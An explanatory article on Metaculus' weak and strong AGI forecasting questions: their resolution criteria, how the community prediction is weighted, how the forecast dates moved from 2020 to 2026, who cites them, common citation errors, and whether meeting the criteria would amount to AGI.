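# The Metaculus AGI questions as evidence: who cites them, and the criticisms

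## The two questions and how their dates are calculated

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where registered users give probabilities for future events. Two of its questions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. The first, open since January 2020, asks when somebody will publicly announce a "weakly general" AI system (the weak question). The second, open since August 2020, asks the same about a "general" AI system and sets harder conditions (the strong question). The site combines users' forecasts into a single date for each question, and many people quote one or the other as a forecast of AGI.

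Metaculus collects probabilities directly from its users and pools them. Nobody stakes money on either question, unlike in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Once the answer to a question is known, Metaculus scores each user against an impartial baseline and against the other forecasters. Some tournaments offer cash prizes, and the company hires a few proven forecasters for client projects, but on ordinary questions people forecast unpaid, for points and a public rank.

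### The weak question

Anthony (2020) opened the weak question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020. The site lists no surname, but the author is presumably Aguirre. The background text cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth thought even odds would not come until 2100 or later. The stated aim was to narrow that range.

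What forecasters are predicting, strictly, is the date on which a system meets the resolution criteria, the written conditions that settle the question. The text in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), as it stood in March 2023, requires a single system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. In a Turing test, judges converse with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was an annual contest of this kind, and its silver medal was for fooling the judges in text alone.
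- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as the Winogrande dataset. These are short sentences with an ambiguous pronoun: if the kettle would not go in the cupboard because it was too small, which of them was too small?
- Reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the American college-entrance exam, of about 2015 to 2020. In 2016 that meant a score of 600. The system must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams. Other mathematics problems are allowed.
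- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The last two items set requirements for how a system is trained as well as how well it performs. A large part of the internet probably includes more than ten SAT exams, so a model trained on it could get every answer right and still fail the SAT condition as written.

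The system must also be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report on its progress while it plays the game. This requirement is meant to rule out a combination of four specialist programs, and is explicitly not a further demand for introspection.

Either a demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could do all this is enough to resolve the question, so nobody has to run the four tests in public. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The question then resolves to the date on which someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later.

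### The strong question

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) opened on 23 August 2020. Its criteria are "completable by at least some humans", a much higher bar than the typical graduate of the weak question. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a mirror of the question on a play-money prediction market, preserves an earlier wording in full:

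- Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which participants can exchange text, images and audio files. "Adversarial" means that the judges have instructions to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants and to unmask the machine. One pass is enough, if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed.
- Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, working autonomously from instructions written for people. The system may use whatever robotic hardware suits the job, and again one demonstration is enough.
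- Score at least 75% on every task, and 90% on average, in the question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that is usually called MMLU. It consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a benchmark of programming tasks, by "top-1 strict accuracy". Strict accuracy gives credit only for a program that passes every test case. Top-1 means that the system submits one answer per problem and cannot produce many and keep the best.

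The unity clause has nearly the same wording in both questions, but the rules for resolution differ slightly. The weak question uses a vote of the question author and two experts only to settle disputes. The other question can resolve through that vote, a demonstration, or a credible statement by the developers, whichever comes first.

The model car task is the biggest difference between the two questions. The weak question includes only tasks done on a screen, whereas the strong one requires a machine that can handle small parts, which software progress alone will not produce.

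Metaculus has since relaxed one threshold. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records that by March 2026 the MMLU item required only the 90% average. A system that averaged 93% but scored 70% in one subject would now pass this item, though it would have failed under the earlier wording. The change is small, but forecasts made before and after it are for slightly different questions.

The questions' names have changed more than their thresholds. Early readers who quoted the weak question on a discussion forum reproduced the Loebner, SAT and Atari conditions under a definition of "an artificial general intelligence". By March 2023 the same conditions defined an "AI system", and the title said "weakly general AI". One web address for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* still contains the words "first artificial general intelligence system". An address for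 the strong question contains the same phrase, so this would be poor evidence alone, but together with the quoted definition it makes the renaming almost certain. A reference to "the Metaculus AGI date" from the first half of 2020 can only mean the weak question, because the strong question did not yet exist. For the next year or two the phrase could mean either, and a reader has to check the criteria or the date itself to find out which.

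### From individual forecasts to one date

Forecasters on either question use sliders to draw a probability curve over the whole range of dates, rather than entering a single date. They can combine up to five bell-like curves with different weights, and can put some of the probability after the end of the range. In July 2025, Metaculus showed a combined forecast on the weak question that put a 1.5% probability on dates after 2200.

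Metaculus pools these curves into what it calls the Community Prediction. It keeps only each person's latest forecast and leaves out bots by default. It then numbers the forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1, and gives forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n. For a date question, it uses those weights to average the curves. The median is the date when the pooled curve reaches 50%. The site also shows the dates when the curve reaches 25% and 75%, and the span between them is the middle half. A wide middle half can mean that each forecaster is unsure or that confident forecasters disagree, and the published figures do not show which.

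The weighting is steep. With N active forecasts, the total weight is close to 2(√N − 1)e^√N, and so the newest k forecasts carry a share of about

1 − [(√(N − k) − 1) / (√N − 1)] × e^(√(N − k) − √N).

With N = 1,900, roughly the number of forecasters shown on the strong question, the newest 59 forecasts hold half the weight and the newest 190 hold about 90%. The newest forecast has about 480 times the weight of the one 500 places behind it, and the oldest 950 forecasts together hold about two millionths of the total. Metaculus intends roughly this effect. Its rule of thumb is that about √N people must forecast or update to change the result substantially. Here that is 44 people, who together would hold about 40% of the weight.

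A forecast's age is measured from when it was last updated or reaffirmed, so someone who joined in 2020 and reaffirms an unchanged forecast today has one of the newest. The headline figure of 1,900 forecasters counts all participants, but the date depends mostly on the one or two hundred who updated or reaffirmed their forecasts most recently.

The number of active forecasts is also smaller than the number of participants. People can withdraw a forecast, and by default the site withdraws it after 10% of the question's lifetime unless they renew it. The weak question runs from 2020 to 2200, so that takes 18 years and no forecasts have been withdrawn by default yet. Withdrawals have a limited effect on how concentrated the weight is. If only 1,000 forecasts were active, the newest 42 would carry half the weight and the newest 136 about 90%.

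### The dates since 2020

Only approximate figures are available for the first forecasts. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported a weak median of January 2026 and said this was about 25 years earlier than the median forecast made in early 2020, which implies that the earlier median was around 2050. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts published by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that the strong median was about 50 years away in 2020. Most of the later figures come from Metaculus' own pages.

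| Date of forecast | Weak question: median (middle half) | Strong question: median (middle half) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | not yet open | The Decoder |
| Late 2020 | – | about 2070 | 80,000 Hours |
| 28 Jan 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (10 Sep 2025 – 5 Oct 2029) | – | Metaculus |
| 18 Jul 2025 | 2 May 2027 (28 Dec 2025 – 9 May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| 9 Aug 2025 | – | Jul 2032 (28 Nov 2027 – Dec 2041) | Metaculus |
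| 30 Oct 2025 | 17 Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (13 Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | Anthony, on Metaculus |
| 15 Mar 2026 | – | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| 20 Jun 2026 | 23 Jun 2028 (11 Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (20 Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) | Metaculus |
| Probably late Oct 2026 | 3 Sep 2027 (23 Sep 2026 – 1 Nov 2029) | 8 Nov 2030 (26 Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | Metaculus |
| 5 Dec 2026 | – | 29 Apr 2030 | Metaculus |

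The late October row could date from as early as July. Comments on the weak question had grown from 617 in June to 682 by then, which fits either month.

Most of the fall came before 2025. The dates then moved later for a while. 80,000 Hours noted that over the year to February 2026, both the 25% and the 50% dates on the strong question had moved back by two years. The weak median was 22 months away in January 2025, nearly 24 in October 2025 and 24 in June 2026, so for a year and a half the forecast date moved later by about as much time as had passed. By the autumn of 2026 it was about ten months away. The strong median was between six and a half and eight years away in each reading from August 2025 to June 2026, but less than three and a half years away in December 2026.

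The interquartile ranges are wide throughout, but people usually quote the median without them. In the autumn figures, forecasters gave a 25% chance that the strong question would resolve after October 2036, six years past the median. If the October dating is right, they also gave a 25% chance that the weak question's resolution date would fall before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. That makes sense under the rule on resolution dates, since a later ruling could find that a system already on the market had met the criteria. Old, unrevised forecasts might also contribute, though the weighting keeps their share small.

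Metaculus also changed the range of the strong question. In August 2025 it ran to December 2199, and the pooled forecast gave a 1.4% probability to later dates. By March 2026 the range ended around 2080. All the probability forecasters give to later dates is now combined into a single figure, so the pooled forecast no longer distinguishes AGI in 2090 from AGI in 2190 or never. The median and the middle half of the forecast fall decades before the new limit, so cutting off the tail should not move them directly. It may have had an indirect effect, because people shape their curves with sliders and a shorter range could lead them to make the long tails shorter. Between October 2025 and June 2026 the 75% date moved four years earlier, from 2045 to 2041, while the median moved by only four months, but changes in forecasters' opinions could explain this equally well.

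The shorter range also means that forecasts lapse sooner by default, after about six years instead of eighteen (ten per cent of the question's lifetime). The first forecasts, from August 2020, would have started to lapse in August 2026 if the default applies to forecasts that old, but the weighting rule had already reduced their influence to almost nothing.

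## Who cites the forecasts, and the case for using them

The Metaculus dates appear in headlines, policy reports, careers advice and campaign material. Some writers want a date for AGI, while others want evidence that expectations are changing, a forecast to compare with surveys of AI researchers, or a reason to prepare now. A flaw in the forecast matters more for some of these uses than for others. For example, a date that is always ten years too early is useless in a headline, but it can still show which way opinion is moving.

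Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, a page about the site's methods, describes a question on the arrival of AGI as "one of our most-cited" and lists news articles that quote the AGI forecasts. The description would fit either AGI question. The page also promotes the company's services to businesses, so it isn't a neutral source on the site's influence, but the claim is believable given who else quotes the forecast dates.

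### A date for AGI

The Decoder's 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* takes the date in its headline from the median of the weak question. The headline omits the word "weak", but the first sentence includes it. The article also reports the strong question's median, which was then October 2031, nearly six years later. The weak question's median date, January 2026, has since passed, and the question is still open. This does not make the forecast wrong, because a median gives only even odds that the event will happen by that date, but "predicts human-like AI by 2026" suggests more confidence than that.

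*Timelines to AGI*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, is more careful. It lists a "Metaculus Weak AGI estimate" of a 50% chance by 2027, so readers can see which question it used and what the date means. It also lists ranges from two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio (2028 to 2043, with 90% confidence) and Geoffrey Hinton (2028 to 2053). Neither range is for the weak question's mixture of SAT problems and an Atari game, so the earlier Metaculus date doesn't show that its forecasters expect faster progress than Bengio or Hinton do.

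AI companies can also publish their own dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, citing an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* describes Anthropic as the only AI company its author knew of with an official AGI timeline. Such a forecast may draw on knowledge of unreleased systems, which most Metaculus users lack, but it also comes from a company that benefits when people believe it.

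### Comparison with AI researchers

The best-known comparison is in Roser (2023), *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years*, an Our World in Data article that the World Economic Forum republished in February 2023. It charts the forecasts of 1,128 people: 812 AI experts from three surveys, 315 Metaculus forecasters, and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who based her estimate on trends in the computation used to train AI. As of November 2022, the Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2040.

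Roser links to the Metaculus question without saying that there are two. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, an analysis from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the medians on 31 October 2022 as 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI. The date in Roser's chart therefore shows that it used the strong question. With the weak question, the chart would have put the Metaculus forecast twelve years earlier and shown a much larger gap between Metaculus users and the experts.

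Roser acknowledges that the forecasters are not AI experts, and that Cotra's study concerns a system that would change the world far more than the one Metaculus describes. His article concludes that experts disagree widely, and that most people who study the matter see at least even odds of transformative AI within 50 years. Both conclusions would stand without the Metaculus forecast, since half of the 356 researchers in the 2022 survey gave a date before 2061 and Cotra had moved her estimate from 2050 to 2040.

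The headcount overstates how many people influence the forecast. Under the weighting rule that Metaculus now describes, the newest 23 of 315 forecasts would carry half the weight and the newest 72 about 90%. So the chart compares a few dozen active forecasters with 812 survey respondents.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave the forecast a numerical weight in a 2023 review of published timelines. Its staff judged how likely each source was to be well calibrated on this problem, meaning that its probabilities would match how often the events happen. On average, they gave Metaculus 0.23 out of a total of 1, compared with 0.08 for a survey of 738 AI researchers. The highest weight, 0.40, went to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong records on Metaculus and in forecasting contests. Epoch used the strong question's median as of 11 October 2022, which was 2039, and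 warned that the accuracy of Metaculus users on long-term AI questions was "unclear".

Epoch's weighted average gave a 57% chance of AGI by 2050. Without Metaculus, and with the other weights scaled up to make up for its share, the figure would have been about 55%. Here too, the Metaculus forecast mostly agreed with the other sources.

Epoch AI's later forecasting work has focused on other evidence. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, from January 2026, scored one-year forecasts from a separate survey and found them mostly right about benchmarks but mixed on real-world effects. *The future of AI*, a list of the group's work from November 2025 to July 2026, does not mention Metaculus in its titles or summaries.

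AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a combined Metaculus and Manifold estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, alongside a survey of researchers with a much later median and AI companies that say 2027 or 2028. The group, which models AI progress, treats the disagreement between these sources as a reason to make its own forecast.

Readers can easily mistake Metaculus forecasters for a panel of specialists. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, an explainer on AI safety, listed Metaculus as evidence of what experts think. A reader fairly objected that anybody can forecast on Metaculus, and that a footnote would not be enough to correct the impression. 80,000 Hours separates AI researchers from Metaculus users and treats the latter as experts in forecasting, which is defensible as long as it keeps describing them that way.

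### Evidence of a trend

A change in the forecast date is in some ways better evidence than the date itself. If the criteria are too easy, or the forecasters are unusually excited about AI, the median will be too early. But if that error stays constant, it doesn't affect how much the median moves between two points in time.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the forecast this way in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND. They report that the median moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. They do not name the question in this passage, but both dates fit the strong one. They add that the question's criteria "set a lower bar than many common definitions of AGI".

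Forecasters have moved their AGI dates both later and earlier. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, tracked these changes and found that the Metaculus community, Dario Amodei and several well-known independent forecasters moved later between 2025 and 2026. Of the people it tracked, only Benjamin Todd, who wrote the 80,000 Hours review, moved earlier during 2025. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 then moved earlier. The strong median did not start moving earlier until after June.

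The weak point of the subtraction argument is that the errors may not stay constant. The strong question had about 315 forecasters in late 2022 and has about 1,900 now, so most of today's forecasters arrived after Roser's chart. If they differ from the early users, the date can move without anyone changing their mind. This might explain a movement of a year or two, but a drop of several decades is too large to attribute to it with any confidence.

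### Reasons to prepare

80,000 Hours gives career advice to readers who have to decide whether AGI might arrive early enough to affect their plans. Its review therefore compares the dates by which sources give AGI a 25% chance of arriving. These dates suit the purpose better than medians because a one-in-four chance of a major change is worth planning for. As of February 2026, the Metaculus date was 2029. The review concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, though it calls none of the forecasts especially reliable. It objects that the Metaculus criteria require robotic skills but leave out long projects and original scientific insight, and that the forecasters seem unusually interested in AI.

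Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts as planners use military scenarios. Officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is, because the consequences would be serious. They argue that a credible chance of AGI by 2029 is likewise enough to justify having a plan for it, even if the median forecast is 2033 or later. They also propose triggers for changing course, such as AI systems that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research.

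A Metaculus date is less useful for choosing between plans. As the RAND report points out, an official cannot learn from a probability alone whether a particular policy would change it. Forecasters would have to answer conditional questions, such as how the date would move if governments restricted the supply of chips, and neither AGI question is conditional.

### The case for using the forecasts

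Most of these writers know the faults of the Metaculus questions, and several list them on the same page as the forecast date. Their main argument for using the forecasts is that the alternatives have worse faults.

One advantage of the Metaculus questions is that they have written criteria. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, a chart of forecasts by different people, had to combine several definitions of AGI. Its author notes that some individuals use different definitions at different times, and counts it as "a big advantage" of Metaculus that everyone there forecasts the same question. Surveys also ask everyone the same questions, but small changes in wording can produce very different answers. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. 80,000 Hours finds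 the gap hard to explain, since an occupation is just a bundle of tasks. Metaculus' wording surely affects its answers too, but readers can check the criteria to see what is being forecast.

The site also keeps a public history of its forecasts, whereas pundits, as *Less Noise, More Truth* complains, rarely have to answer for their predictions. In the autumn of 2022, Epoch, the Forecasting Research Institute and Roser recorded the strong median within a few weeks of one another, as 2039, 2040 and 2040 respectively. Their agreement makes the citations easy to check and lets readers tell years later which question Roser used, though it isn't evidence that the forecast was right.

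Surveys quickly go out of date. The 2026 RAND report still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one, and that survey cannot reflect anything that has happened since. Metaculus users can revise a forecast whenever they like. Roser notes that their expected date came forward by about a decade in the spring of 2022, after a run of AI results that surprised many people. Such revisions are useful only if they respond to real information.

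Roser argues that groups can give surprisingly accurate probabilities if they have good incentives and regular feedback. Metaculus designs its scores to reward people for stating their true beliefs, and reports that events its crowd gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the method works on questions with known answers. It applies only partly to the two AGI questions, because neither has resolved and so forecasters have had no feedback on them.

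The last argument is that forecasts made by other methods moved in the same direction. The researchers' median for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. Cotra's estimate, which started from computing trends, moved ten years earlier. Sarma and colleagues say that this consistency across "independent methods strengthens the signal".

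These forecasts are not fully independent. Epoch notes that people who forecast by judgement may use forecasting models as inputs, and all of these groups saw the same AI systems come out. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate measurements would be. It still counts against the explanation that the Metaculus dates moved earlier only because of the site's users or criteria, since researchers answering a different question revised their answers in the same direction.

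### Common errors in citing them

Metaculus says outright that it is not a prediction market, but Longterm Wiki cites it for a "Prediction Market Aggregate", and the RAND report discusses it together with "other prediction markets". The mistake also affects the RAND report's reasoning. Two of the weaknesses it lists, that long questions tie up traders' money and that rich participants can manipulate a thin market, don't apply to a site where nobody stakes money. One of the strengths it lists, the financial incentive to be accurate, doesn't apply either.

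A caption in the 80,000 Hours review says that the "mean estimate" fell from 50 years to five, but the figures are medians. The mean and median of forecasts like these can differ widely. In August 2025 the strong question had a median of July 2032, but the pooled forecast put 1.4% of its probability after 2199. That tail alone would make the mean more than two years later than if the same probability sat at the median date. If forecasters give any chance to "never", the forecast still has a median date but no mean.

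A footnote in the RAND report gives the same drop, from 50 years to five, for estimates of both "weak" and "strong" AGI. Those figures cannot be right for the weak question, whose median was about 30 years away in early 2020 and less than two years away in January 2025.

Other forecasts don't always use the same definition as Metaculus. According to Epoch, Samotsvety was forecasting a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. That definition leaves out the model car task in the Metaculus question, although the 80,000 Hours table lists the two definitions as the same. The two dates can still be compared, but part of any difference comes from the definitions.

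Some citations of the forecasts contain outdated figures. The text of the 80,000 Hours review gives a 50% date of 2033, seven years from the February 2026 reading, but the caption above it still gives five years. The text gives 2029 as the 25% date, but the summary table gives 2027, a figure from January 2025. The footnote in the RAND report also gives five years, perhaps because the report relied on the 80,000 Hours review, although the report's own chapter gives 2033. Language models drafted most of the RAND report and each coauthor then checked every reference, so even fairly thorough checking can miss this kind of inconsistency.

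Old forecasts stay in circulation even longer when they are copied. The World Economic Forum's version of Roser's article still gave 2040 in July 2024, although The Decoder had reported a median of October 2031 for the strong question the year before. Longterm Wiki's "Prediction Market Aggregate" is 2040 to 2045, while its page on the strong question gave September 2032 in March 2026. By 5 December 2026 the median was April 2030, and the 80,000 Hours figures, "five years" in the caption and 2033 in the text, were both out of date.

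## Whether meeting the criteria would mean AGI

Even an up-to-date median only forecasts when some system will meet the written criteria, and people disagree about how close that would be to AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there". Both Metaculus questions were still open. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra with tests that researchers have proposed, points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. A system might therefore pass a checklist like Metaculus' and still fall well short of AGI, or count as AGI without ever passing it.

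### Passing without being AGI

Almost every task on the two lists is short. The longest conversation lasts two hours, an exam question takes minutes, and only building the model car might take a person much longer. No task requires a system to run a project for several weeks, learn a job from colleagues or discover something new. 80,000 Hours concludes that a model could "easily satisfy" the strong question's definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs or help automate research. Sarma and colleagues, by contrast, define AGI mainly as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

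Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that the system that settles the strong question will not deserve to be called AGI. This is weak evidence, because the market has few traders and its creator judges the outcome. The creator's proposed test is more useful. It is whether the system has a fundamental limitation that stops it from, say, running a company or developing new medicines, or only needs more computing power and resources.

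A model can do much better on exams than on practical tasks, as Astra's scores show. According to OpenAI figures collected by AGI Society, Astra got 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It got 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench.

Learning on the job is harder to judge. The weak question does include a learning task, but it allows up to 100 hours of play for one Atari game. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that models improved when they played a complex board game repeatedly. That was in July, before Astra. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions, and 99.9% with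 a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. So the best models can work out a new environment as they go, but there is much less evidence that they get better at a job through repetition.

The rest of the objection has lost force since people first made it, when models were poor at tasks that took days. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reported in July that AI systems had completed week-long programming tasks. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal model generated the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it. The criteria still don't test for long projects or original research, but general models could do a good deal of both before even the weak question resolved. A system that meets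 the criteria now is therefore unlikely to be good only at exams.

### AGI that does not pass

The requirement for physical skill is the clearest reason the strong question could resolve only after AGI has arrived. 80,000 Hours calls the definition "overly stringent" on this point, because robotics lags behind other abilities and a system could do remote work or scientific research without being able to assemble anything. The lag may be shrinking. Import AI describes an Anthropic test in which a model had to make a four-legged robot carry out a series of tasks. In August 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 could not do them at all, and people working with its help took 181 minutes. In May 2026 Opus 4.7, working alone, finished all but one in under ten minutes. But it failed to reposition a ball, and fitting together the small parts of a model car is surely harder.

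The Turing tests have a different problem, which is that a system can pass only if its developer wants it to. A commenter on one of the questions noted that a judge could identify any mainstream chatbot by asking how to make chemical weapons, because it would politely refuse. A person might refuse too, but probably in a different tone. In a 2025 experiment by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine and then said which was which. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when its instructions included a persona to play, but only 36% of the time without one, even though the model was equally intelligent in both cases.

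The limit on SAT exams in the training data has nothing to do with ability either. Developers rarely disclose exactly what they train on, and they have little reason to remove old exams to meet a forecasting site's criteria.

The rules partly address this by accepting a credible statement from the developers that their system could do everything on the list. But the developers would make one only if they cared about the question. Without such a statement or a staged test, either question could stay open for years after very capable AI exists. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, by whybyfire, argues that this has already happened, and that the weak question has been "resolved in spirit" since 2020. That date is far too early for most definitions of AGI, but the claim shows how little the formal date might mean to someone interested in the idea behind the question.

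### Training a system for the test

A developer could also pass by preparing a model for the specific test items. A participant in a forum discussion of the weak question gave the example of fine-tuning (further training) an existing language model, such as GPT-5, on SAT mathematics, Winogrande sentences and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would be a single network that could discuss an exam answer or describe what was happening in the game, as the "unified system" clause requires, but it might be no better than before at anything else.

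The clause excludes a bundle of separate programs but allows a fine-tuned network. The limits on training are a greater obstacle. Fine-tuning on the game could use no more than the equivalent of 100 hours of play, which rules out the usual method of letting a program play for years of game time, and the SAT exams would still have to stay out of the training data.

Another participant replied that nobody seemed to be doing this. That is a fair point, since there is almost nothing to gain from it, but the lack of incentive is also a problem for the forecast. If a general model is already good enough and lacks only some training on an old video game, the date the question resolves will depend on when somebody bothers to provide that training.

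### The weak question's items in 2026

The best-known tally of the four items comes from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who writes about AI. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he posted on X in February 2026 that three had reportedly been met: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd schemas by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. Only the Atari game remained. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he returned to the list in March, citing a post by Stefan Schubert. Both reports give the SAT threshold as 75%, but it is the 75th percentile of students.

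The tally reasonably summarizes what AI can do, but not the question's status, because it credits three different models and the criteria require one system that does everything. The items also look less settled when examined individually.

No model has formally passed the Turing test item. Five-minute chats with GPT-4.5 are good evidence that a current model could pass, but they were not a Loebner-type contest, and the Loebner Prize no longer runs. For Astra, AGI Society could list only evidence from earlier GPT models.

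The Winograd item is almost certainly met by now, because today's models are much stronger than GPT-3 and GPT-4, which fell short. OpenAI's papers report Winogrande scores of about 78% for GPT-3 and 87.5% for GPT-4, both below the required 90%. GPT-3 scored nearly 90% on the original schemas, but the criterion specifies a more robust version.

Given what Astra can do with research-level problems, AI's ability to do the mathematics on the SAT is no longer in doubt. It is not known whether any leading model meets the training condition, and most of them probably do not.

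The *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion appears to be unmet, at least by a general system. Specialised programs can explore the whole first level, but usually not fast enough. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares a new exploration method with an established one, Go-Explore, which reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62% of runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 million frames, or about 194 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second. So only about 31% of all runs got there within 194 hours, and fewer within the 100-hour limit. The new method did about equally well, and neither program can hold a conversation or sit an exam.

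A headline about an AI beating the game would not show that it had met this criterion either. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that a player can finish the first level after visiting 15 of the 24 rooms, but the criterion requires visiting all of them.

The weak question therefore remains open mainly because it includes a game that few AI developers have a commercial reason to care about, a training condition that outsiders cannot check, and tests that nobody has organised. By late 2026, the bigger problem with this question is that its criteria are too strict. The strong question is different because it requires assembling a model car, which takes an important skill that machines may lack.

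### What a flawed measure can show about a trend

80,000 Hours has had to defend its use of the strong question. It cited the forecast in support of AGI by 2030 when it explained a change of strategy in 2025, and David Mathers objected in the comments. He argued that passing a few benchmarks, building a model car and imitating a person was not the same as being able to replace any given knowledge worker. Any system that passed might turn out to be that capable, or to be within a year or two of it, but he called this "a highly substantive assumption".

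The reply conceded that the question was a "mediocre proxy" for AGI. 80,000 Hours had included it mainly to show how far views had shifted. 80,000 Hours defined AGI as a system that matches at least half of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This definition leaves out the robotics in the Metaculus question and adds the learning that Mathers had found missing from it. The reply also asked for a better forecast to show a wider audience, but the discussion produced no firm candidate.

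This argument supports the direction of the trend, since even badly chosen tests can show that forecasters have become more optimistic about AI. Sarma and colleagues also call the direction "robust", because forecasts have moved earlier under several definitions of AGI, but they say precise dates depend heavily on definitions and methods.

It works less well for the size of the shift, which 80,000 Hours wanted to show. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. The wording alone made one shift nearly four times as large as the other. The fall of several decades on Metaculus was similarly measured with one set of criteria, and a different set might have produced a fall half or twice as large.

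Another difficulty with any checklist is that the question cannot resolve before a system can meet the last of the four items. While all four are far away, a general advance in AI brings all of them closer, and the forecast moves with it. Once three are within reach, only news about the fourth affects the forecast.

The weak question shows what happens when only a few criteria are left. Its median was 2028 in October 2022 and fell to January 2026 the next year, but by June 2026 Metaculus showed it back at 2028. It returned to the same year even though AI had advanced in the meantime from just before ChatGPT to models that can complete a week's programming. The fall in the early 2020s was evidence about AI as a whole, but the later movements probably have more to do with an Atari game and the chances of anyone staging the tests. The strong question is less affected so far, though it will have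 the same problem if robotics becomes the only unmet criterion.

### Which question the forecasters are answering

All of this assumes that forecasters read the criteria. They may instead be giving a date for their own idea of AGI, which the questions make easy. The weak question's background text, in the copy from Metaculus (2023), describes a "stunning diversity of opinion about when general AI may arrive" and discusses surveys on human-level AI before it lists the four tests. A forecaster who skims the list and gives a date for general AI is arguably giving the question's author the information he wanted.

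In forum discussions of the two questions, some people expect forecasters to stick fairly closely to the criteria, while others suspect that forecasters mostly respond to the title. The difference matters to anyone who cites a date, because the objections above apply in full only if forecasters follow the criteria. If they follow their own ideas of AGI instead, the Atari game and the model car hardly matter, but the questions also lose the advantage over surveys that a written definition is supposed to give them.

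Metaculus could test whether forecasters are responding to the title or the criteria by showing the same criteria to two random groups, with "general AI" in the title for only one of them. If the groups gave different dates, the title would be responsible. Metaculus could also ask for a separate date for each criterion. One system cannot be more likely to meet all the criteria by a given year than to meet any one of them, so anyone whose overall forecast was earlier than their date for the model car could not be following the criteria.

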